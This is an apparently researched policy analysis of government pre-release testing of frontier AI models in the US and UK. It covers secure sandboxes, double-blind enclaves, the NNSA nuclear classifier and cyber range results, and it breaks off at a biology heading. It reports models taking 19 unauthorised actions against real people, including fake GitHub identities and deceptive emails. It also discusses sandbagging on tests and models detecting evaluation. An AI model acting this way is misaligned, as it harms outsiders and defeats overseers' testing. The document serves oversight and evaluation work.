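The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending, and other reports add Google. Companies that weren't invited received no official information about the framework's contents.

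It is unclear how much the large developers had seen beforehand. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Semafor wrote on the day of the briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the draft was rough.

What is known of the contents comes mostly from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

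- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once a company has released them.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- "Employees would be limited from accessing models" during that time.
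- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The line about employees could refer to the company's staff or the government's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean that the company's staff would have less use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the review would slow the company's research. But the order calls for protection against insider risk, and a limit on government employees would fit that just as well.

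Nolan also reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The companies may have raised no objection without signing anything, so it would be a mistake to count every company there as a participant.

The officials promised a public event later in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described how a coalition of groups on the left and right had called for the framework's release. But it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No outlet appears to have reported its publication since then, or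 named a model that has gone through it.

The White House did publicize a different document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September after a meeting with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds oversight by company boards. Under this plan, the companies mainly monitor themselves. Better internal controls might help a company notice a dangerous ability sooner, but neither account describes a term that gives a security agency access to a model.

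Officials told the testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has still published assessments of Chinese open-weight models since June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its users.

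### How voluntary is voluntary?

A developer that declines to sign a testing agreement breaks no law. In June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, called Meta the lone holdout among the major American developers. The administration publicly pressed Meta to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta attended the August briefing and signed the September commitment, but neither is a testing agreement. There is no public record that Meta has signed one, and no report that it has been penalized.

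The same week, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the limited launch in a memo, which said the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two weeks after Axios' report.

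In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Forlini says this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Anthropic had been giving government testers access since 2024, but that didn't protect it from a compulsory measure, and a company that refused to cooperate would presumably be no safer.

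Companies also face commercial pressure. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, which makes the government a more valuable customer. The termination of contracts under the same memorandum gives suppliers another reason to avoid a dispute. A source told Axios that Trump's AI framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

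Ropes & Gray describes a slower way that a voluntary scheme can become nearly compulsory. Once most large companies take part, customers and courts may come to expect participation from any careful developer and see a company that stays out as reckless. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

Developers have some freedom in deciding whether to join. The companies had enough bargaining power to get the period of access cut by two-thirds, and Meta held out while five competitors signed. But once officials are worried about a particular model, its developer has much less freedom, because they can use export controls or ask for a delay that the company would find awkward to refuse. A formal testing agreement doesn't change this much.

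Smaller developers have nearly the opposite problem. Semafor reports industry concern that companies that missed the briefing won't volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Open-weight developers can't tell whether they could submit a model, and Nolan found that some worried customers would switch to closed models that look "government-approved".

Congress could replace these arrangements with a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A law would at least give companies that weren't invited the same terms as everyone else.

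### Britain's access

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also has no statutory basis and cannot require developers to provide a model. Its access dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before and after release. Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these aren't legally binding. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do so.

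British testers have gained deep access despite lacking legal powers. In July 2026 they tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating false identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The known American terms on confidentiality and insider risk protect the company and the government from each other, but they don't cover harm to outsiders.

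Britain's arrangement is probably closer to voluntary in the ordinary sense, because most frontier developers are American and a British minister can't put US export controls on their models. Developers can also withdraw more easily for the same reason. Section 3 could also make British access depend partly on the US government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If they can be, American officials will have a say in whether British testers see a covered model early. If they can't be, a developer that follows the framework may have to decide whether testing by UK AISI counts as a release.

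### How far the terms reach into research

Nearly all this access is to a finished or nearly finished model. The table lists when each arrangement first lets officials learn something, as far as the public record shows.

| Arrangement | Earliest information | Reach into research |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Written report on planned training | Yes, but no access to the model |
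| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Test before release | Joint research, on subjects the parties agree |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Updates on coming models | Some, but never in force |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | A developer's question about a model under development | Only if the developer asks |
| August 2026 framework | Test of up to 30 days, close to launch | None known |
| NSPM-11 | Joint work on security, at no fixed stage | Yes, on protecting AI systems |
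| UK AISI's memoranda | Test before release | Joint research, on subjects the parties agree |

The words "under development" in section 3 offer the best basis for earlier access. Someone has to test an unfinished model to find out whether it passes the threshold, so the NSA would learn roughly how capable it was well before the 30 days began. Developers have a reason to ask for this, because they want to know early whether the framework will affect their launch. But officials at the August briefing reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible rather than early versions.

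That preference is defensible because a model's abilities can change until the end of training, so early results may soon be out of date, and the government has few people to repeat the tests. But acting on it would lose most of the time that earlier access would gain. In the previous section's example, an agency with access during research learned of the capability on day 20, compared with day 60 under the generous reading of the order.

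CAISI's "targeted research" might fill some of the gap, but its announcement doesn't identify the subjects, and research on testing methods can go ahead without anyone from the government seeing the next model. NSPM-11 is more specific. In it, Trump directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing, research and development. Its purpose is to protect the technology rather than to measure what unreleased models can do, though an NSA engineer who helps a company guard the weights of an unannounced model will know that the model exists.

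## How a shared sandbox is designed

The agreements and the executive order cover who may test a model, but an agency also needs a way to test it without either side revealing its secrets. The White House hasn't published details of the high-security environment that its August framework reportedly requires. More information is public about two pilots of encrypted sandboxes, models running at the Energy Department's laboratories, and a project on nuclear weapons that Anthropic and the government began in 2024.

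### What each side has to hide

The developer mainly wants to protect the weights, but it may also want to hide the code that runs the model, which can reveal the model's design. Even UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The agency's secrets are mostly in its test questions. A test of nuclear knowledge may contain facts about weapon design, and a hacking test may describe a network that the agency wants to defend or break into. Even without such details, a list of questions shows what the agency is worried about, and sometimes what it doesn't know.

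Hiding the questions also makes the results more reliable, because a model can score well on questions it saw in training. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Scores that are too low are a greater danger for a security agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train its model to underperform on particular tests, and the agency would then miss a dangerous ability. Developers may have a motive to do this under Executive Order 14409, since a model that scores below the classified threshold avoids the review.

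The sandbox must also contain the model. When British testers gave two frontier models internet access in July 2026, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against outsiders. A hacking test is much safer on a closed copy of a network, although the copy may leave out things that would help or hinder a real attacker.

### From entry to deletion

Suppose the NSA wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into the control systems of a power station. The agency and the developer have to settle six things:

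- What enters. The test needs the model, software that lets it run commands, and a copy of the target network. Each side can first supply a mock, a made-up stand-in with the same format as its secret material. The other side can then write and debug its code without seeing the real thing.
- Where it runs. The choices are the developer's servers, the government's, or a cloud company's. Whoever operates the machines can normally read what is on them, so this decision largely determines which side has to trust the other.
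- Who may touch it. The people who maintain the computers don't need to read the questions, and the people who write the questions don't need to copy the weights. Separate permissions reduce the damage that one dishonest employee can do.
- What to log. A log lets each side check that the other kept to the agreement, but a complete record of a test contains the agency's questions. The two sides can share a log of who submitted, approved and ran each piece of code, while the agency alone keeps the questions and answers.
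- What leaves. A score gives away little. A full transcript is more useful, because a specialist can see how close a failed attack came to succeeding, but it also contains more of both sides' secrets.
- What to delete. Removing the model at the end protects the developer. It also prevents the agency from repeating the test if somebody later finds a better method, unless the developer agrees to bring the same version back.

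Most of these solutions come from a 2024 pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot in detail. Each organisation had its own server for its material, and both had to approve the code before it ran on a third machine. That machine then sent the results to the researcher who had started the test, before deleting everything else and shutting down.

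### Remote access to the developer's servers

The simplest design keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers. The agency's testers send questions over the internet and get answers back, much as paying customers would. The government doesn't need to buy powerful computers, and testing can start as soon as the developer opens an account for the testers.

The drawback is that the developer receives the questions as plain text. A company can promise not to log them, and Trask, Messing and colleagues accept that such promises and contracts have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. But the tester has to trust the company, and a contract can't prevent an accidental leak. This design can't be used for classified questions unless the developer's servers are approved for classified information.

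Remote access also limits what testers can learn, because they see the model's answers but can't examine its internal calculations. Those calculations may show that the model has detected a test or is withholding information. A stolen password may also be enough to let a spy in. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data.

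Remote access has one big advantage during research, though, because the newest version of the model is already on the developer's machines. An unfinished model changes every time its training continues, so an agency that had to wait for each version to arrive on a government network would usually be testing an old one.

### A version with fewer refusals

A developer can give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards on the same servers, as CAISI says developers often do. Testers can use this version to learn what a thief could do with the weights, but they also need the ordinary version to learn whether the safeguards work and what a customer could do with the product. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes safeguard testing, in which the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and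 OpenAI's safeguards.

This design doesn't hide the agency's questions any better than ordinary remote access. It also increases the developer's risk, because anyone who obtains a tester's password can use a model that refuses very little. Sensible limits would include a short list of named testers, a closed network, an end date and a ban on using the model for real operations. Public descriptions of CAISI's agreements don't mention such limits, so it's hard to know how strict they are.

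### Weights on a government network

If the questions are classified, the developer can install the model's weights on a classified network, where cleared staff can ask it anything without the company seeing the questions. If the agreement allows, they can also examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to check for hidden abilities.

Classified networks that can run AI models already exist, partly because of the cloud industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to a 2013 partnership between the intelligence agencies and Amazon, which went on to build servers for secret and top secret data. Amazon also became one of Anthropic's largest investors. A developer without such a partner would have had more work before an agency could run its model on a classified network.

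The installation creates a second place from which to steal the weights. CSIS argues that partnerships between AI companies and national laboratories widen the "attack surface", the places where an intruder can try to get in, because data moves among organisations with uneven security. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but CSIS points out that the systems for training AI, preparing data and working with outside partners are often less restricted. A spy could target the partner with the weakest security without entering the classified network.

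CSIS also warns that if hackers entered a nuclear laboratory's systems to steal an AI company's secrets, the US government might think they were preparing an attack on its nuclear weapons and respond much more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial spying. The prospect of such a response could deter some thieves, but the response itself could turn a theft into an international crisis. The argument is strongest for shared research systems, because a test room with no outside connection offers fewer ways in, though somebody still has to carry each new model into it.

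The government is also short of suitable computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a cluster for testing frontier models would need 128 to 512 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. That is far fewer than the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running it requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A cluster of 128 could therefore run nine copies at most, which is plenty for short questions but too few for hacking tests that need many attempts lasting hours each.

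Protecting the cluster would probably take more effort than buying the chips. The Federation of American Scientists wants an isolated facility at Security Level 5, the highest level in the research organisation RAND's scheme, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. It proposes this as part of a much larger CAISI that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lowest running cost is nearly seven times CAISI's present budget of $10 million. For less sensitive tests, it proposes that CAISI borrow the Energy Department's computers, which is a reasonable way to start.

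### Enclaves that hide both secrets

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything a program holds in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce digital signatures that nobody else can forge. When software loads, the chip calculates and signs a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. Users can compare this fingerprint with the one they expect before they send anything secret.

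Trask, Messing and colleagues give an example of how this helps two parties who don't trust each other. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a simple program that compares two numbers and outputs only the name of the richer one. Each checks that the enclave is running this program, sends in their balance, and gets the answer. The program then deletes the balances.

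Testing an AI model is harder, because the developer's code and the tester's code may be secret too. Neither side wants to run code that it can't read, since it could copy the other side's material and send it out. The proposed solution is a list of permitted operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. Software then checks that the hidden parts of each side's code use only operations on the list. A full test has seven steps:

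1. The developer prepares its model and the tester prepares its questions.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mocks.
5. Both upload their secret material and code through encrypted connections.
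6. Each reviews the visible parts of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

The 2024 pilot tested the procedure without real secrets. Anthropic used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of a frontier model, and UK AISI used five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its confidential datasets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

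*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied the private weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects including cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, and most of the remaining effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

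OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers. The technical report supports a weaker conclusion. The team decided that replacing Google's proprietary code would take too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system to check its fingerprint. An enclave should protect the tester unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together, but in this test Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the enclave's report on its own software.

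A security agency could reduce that problem by using a government machine or a cloud company with no stake in the model. It would also need official approval to put classified questions on the machine, since encryption alone doesn't satisfy the rules for classified information. Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used a small model that had been on sale for about a year, in an enclave with a single 80-gigabyte processor. The largest models need many processors, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model even if the messages are encrypted.

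Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for government and cyber security tests. So far the public pilots have used questions and answers, and nobody has reported one in which a model attacked a simulated network for hours inside an enclave. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined might help make such tests possible. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on tests in which models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons, but doesn't name a participating developer.

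*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and proposes special hardware that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. An agency could then follow a model's abilities as they grew without receiving the unfinished weights. This would serve the purpose of early access better than any existing arrangement, but somebody would have to build the hardware and persuade developers to install it.

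| Design | Developer's secrets | Agency's secrets | Depth of testing | Cost to government | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Weights stay with the developer | Developer can read the questions | Answers only, and refusals hide some abilities | Lowest | Fastest, and works with unfinished models |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Weights stay, but a stolen password is more dangerous | Developer can read the questions | Answers only, with fewer refusals | Low | Fast once the developer has made the version |
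| Weights on a classified network | A second copy that spies can steal | Best protected | Deepest, if staff may examine the weights | Highest | Slow to set up, and each new version needs installing |
| Enclave | Well protected if the chips are sound | Well protected if the chips and software are sound | Mostly fixed questions so far | Little extra computing, but much staff time | Quick to run, slow to agree |

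No single design suits every test, so an agency could use remote access for frequent unclassified tests during research, then install the finished model on a classified network for questions it can't show to the company. Enclaves could eventually replace some classified installations, but in 2026 they aren't ready for the largest models or the longest tests.

### How nuclear secrets became a filter

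The best-documented use of a classified sandbox is by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear warheads. NNSA specialists could use classified information to judge whether Claude's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company had released the model publicly the month before, so the test gave the government no warning before release. The NNSA has since tested later Claude models "in their secure cloud environment", an Anthropic manager said in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

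After a year of testing, the two sides started to build a defence. Anthropic describes how they did it without giving the company the classified material:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
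2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.
3. The NNSA supplied example questions, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. This meant that the NNSA didn't have to see real users' conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the artificial questions through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
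5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

The model was taken into the secret environment, and the company received a list of signs of a dangerous conversation that was safe to share. The company did not need the weapon designs. The list presumably leaves out the most sensitive signs, so the filter may miss a question whose danger only a weapon designer would recognise.

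In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying questions and didn't wrongly flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These three figures fit together only if about 73% of the questions were worrying, because all of the mistakes were missed worrying questions:

- Share of all labels that were wrong = 100% − 96.2% = 3.8%
- Share of worrying questions missed = 100% − 94.8% = 5.2%
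- Share of questions that were worrying = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful questions than this test, since almost nobody asks an AI model how to build a bomb. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial questions. If the test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless, and even a perfect result on those 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. A rate of just 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

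When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous questions from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic, so readers can't tell how much worse the classifier does there than on the artificial questions.

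Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon is security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Khlaaf is right that the classifier's figures can't show how dangerous the model is. Only the NNSA's tests could show that, and Anthropic hasn't published the results. But a model might still help someone build a weapon by explaining and combining public information, and the classifier can alert Anthropic to a user with bad intentions even if the model's answers are useless.

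The project also took more than a year to get from the first tests to the classifier, while open-weight models now reach similar cyber abilities in four to seven months. A second attempt could go faster, and Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic also thinks the method would work in other areas of national security. It would be harder to apply to hacking, because security staff routinely make the same requests as attackers.

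### Getting results to the people who need them

In the nuclear case, the people who had to act worked for the developer, and one list was enough. A warning about hacking may have to reach thousands of power companies, hospitals and software makers, where few people have security clearances. If the agency tests a model on a classified network against classified targets, its findings are normally classified too.

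Other governments have the same difficulty. The Center for European Policy Analysis writes that they don't want to depend on classified American assessments, which it contrasts with UK AISI's public evaluation of Mythos, published within a week. But UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star.

The agency can make sharing easier by planning for it before the test. It could run an unclassified version of the test on ordinary commercial equipment alongside the classified one, or agree with the developer on what a public warning may contain. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a section that leaves out their sources and methods so that more people can read it. Such a section in a test report might name the type of equipment to repair without revealing how the model broke into it, although even naming the equipment could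 help an attacker who read the section before the repairs were done.

### Facilities planned and running

The national laboratories come closest to having what a classified sandbox needs. CSIS reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and that Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. But these projects mainly serve the laboratories' own research, which can benefit from a model installed long after its release. Using a sandbox to warn of new capabilities requires early access to models.

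MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, has a Federal AI Sandbox that gives federal agencies computing power for their own data. They use it to build and test their own AI systems, for example to improve weather models or make it easier for people to claim benefits. MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the sandbox's computer, which is in Ashburn, Virginia, has 248 high-end processors and has been running since 2024. Its processor count is within the range of 128 to 512 suggested for testing frontier models, but it is approved only for sensitive unclassified information. MITRE's *Federal AI Sandbox* doesn't mention testing developers' unreleased models.

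The US Congress used the word "sandbox" in a similar way in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) required the Defense Department to create a task force by 1 April 2026 to spread AI sandboxes across the department. The act defines them as secure, isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI without affecting working systems. They must suit both experts and people with little technical skill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, praise the attention to training, but note that the act includes little on how a successful experiment would get into real use. The section doesn't give developers a role in the task force or require anyone to test a model before release.

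The AI test range in NSPM-11 might come closer to a joint sandbox. Section 4(b) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave Trump's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on a plan for computing power. The plan should include high-security computing facilities and "an AI test range for national security use cases". The memorandum doesn't define the range or specify whether developers could bring unreleased models to it. The phrase "use cases" suggests that agencies would mostly test whether AI works for their own missions, but they could also use the same computers to test what a new model might do for an adversary.

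Other parts of the memorandum could make the range more useful. Trump ordered the agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models that work across separate secure networks, and to write standard test methods at suitable classification levels. Several agencies could then use one installed model instead of each asking the developer for a copy, and the developer would have fewer copies to protect.

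The range depends on money from Congress, which was still working on the fiscal 2027 defence act in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a study of how to run commercial online software on the Pentagon's classified networks and a plan for private data centres on military bases. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a framework for deploying AI models quickly and a plan to modernise top secret networks. These measures could make it easier to install a developer's model on a government network, but the Senate committee's summary of its AI measures includes neither a test range nor a sandbox shared with developers.

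## How testers measure what a model can do

An agency with a model in its sandbox still has to decide what to ask of it. "Could this model attack a power company?" is too vague to test, because the answer depends on the company, on how much help the model gets and on what counts as success. Testers turn such a question into a measurement in five steps:

1. Choose a task that would matter if a model could do it. The task can be harmful, such as taking over a company's network, or useful, such as finding the flaws in your own.
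2. Build a test with a result that somebody can check.
3. Get the model's best performance, through the right prompts, tools, time and computing power. Researchers call this elicitation.
4. Compare the result with human experts or earlier models, since a success rate of 40% means little by itself.
5. Set a threshold, the score at which somebody has to act.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

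Hacking tests are the most developed, partly because software can check whether an attack worked and the model can attack a closed copy of a network without hurting anybody. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. UK AISI has four levels of these tasks. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack across many machines.

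In April 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview both kinds of test. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI later used to compare open-weight and closed models. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

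The three full successes probably matter more to a defender than the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts don't affect each other, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p at 30% and ten attempts, that is 97%. The chance would be lower against a real company, because failed attempts set off alarms, which carry no penalty on The Last Ones.

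Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment like a power company's. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached that equipment, so the test couldn't show whether the model could attack it effectively.

UK AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

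These results have several caveats. The models' safeguards were off. Security software ran on the simulated company's computers, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines directly, though the designers had intended them to break into the outer machines first. It's hard to say how much this helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had no success.

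### Getting the best out of a model

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

Elicitation involves removing refusals, but also giving the model software that lets it run commands and see the results, and enough computing power to keep trying. Testers usually measure this computing power in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a range. The model's results were still improving at that limit, and the institute expects more tokens would have improved them further.

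CAISI instead wanted a fair comparison between models when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it controlled their budgets and supporting software. The budget for hacking puzzles was 1 million tokens, but CAISI weights its tokens, so its budgets aren't directly comparable with the British ones. Controlling these conditions is sensible for ranking models, but it can understate what each could do with more help. CAISI says its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budget.

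An agency that wants a warning should spend roughly as much on testing as an adversary would spend on an attack. A foreign intelligence service could afford far more than $168 for an attack, and it could have a skilled person steer the model. UK AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

### How CAISI placed DeepSeek eight months behind

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. It combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task depends on the difference between them:

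- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

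CAISI converted points into months by finding the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models only two months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimate by six months.

| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 44% | 78% |
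| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |

The gap was widest on the hacking test and on the two tests with non-public questions. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material that resembles the public tests, but the private ones may also just be harder. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, which gives readers a reason to check for bias. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which is good evidence that it didn't choose them to make the Chinese model look weak.

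The eight-month figure is also a poor guide to hacking, because CAISI gave equal weight to five fields and hacking is only one of them. UK AISI's five-month figure for the same model on short cyber tasks is more useful to an agency worried about intrusions.

Results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, show how much the choice of field can matter. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. They found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, although it finished the range in one of its ten attempts.

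The testing firm Artificial Analysis, though, ranked Kimi K3 behind only the two newest American models on general ability. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap. Both findings can be right, since a model can nearly match its rivals at coding and office work but be well behind them at building attacks.

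### Biology and chemistry

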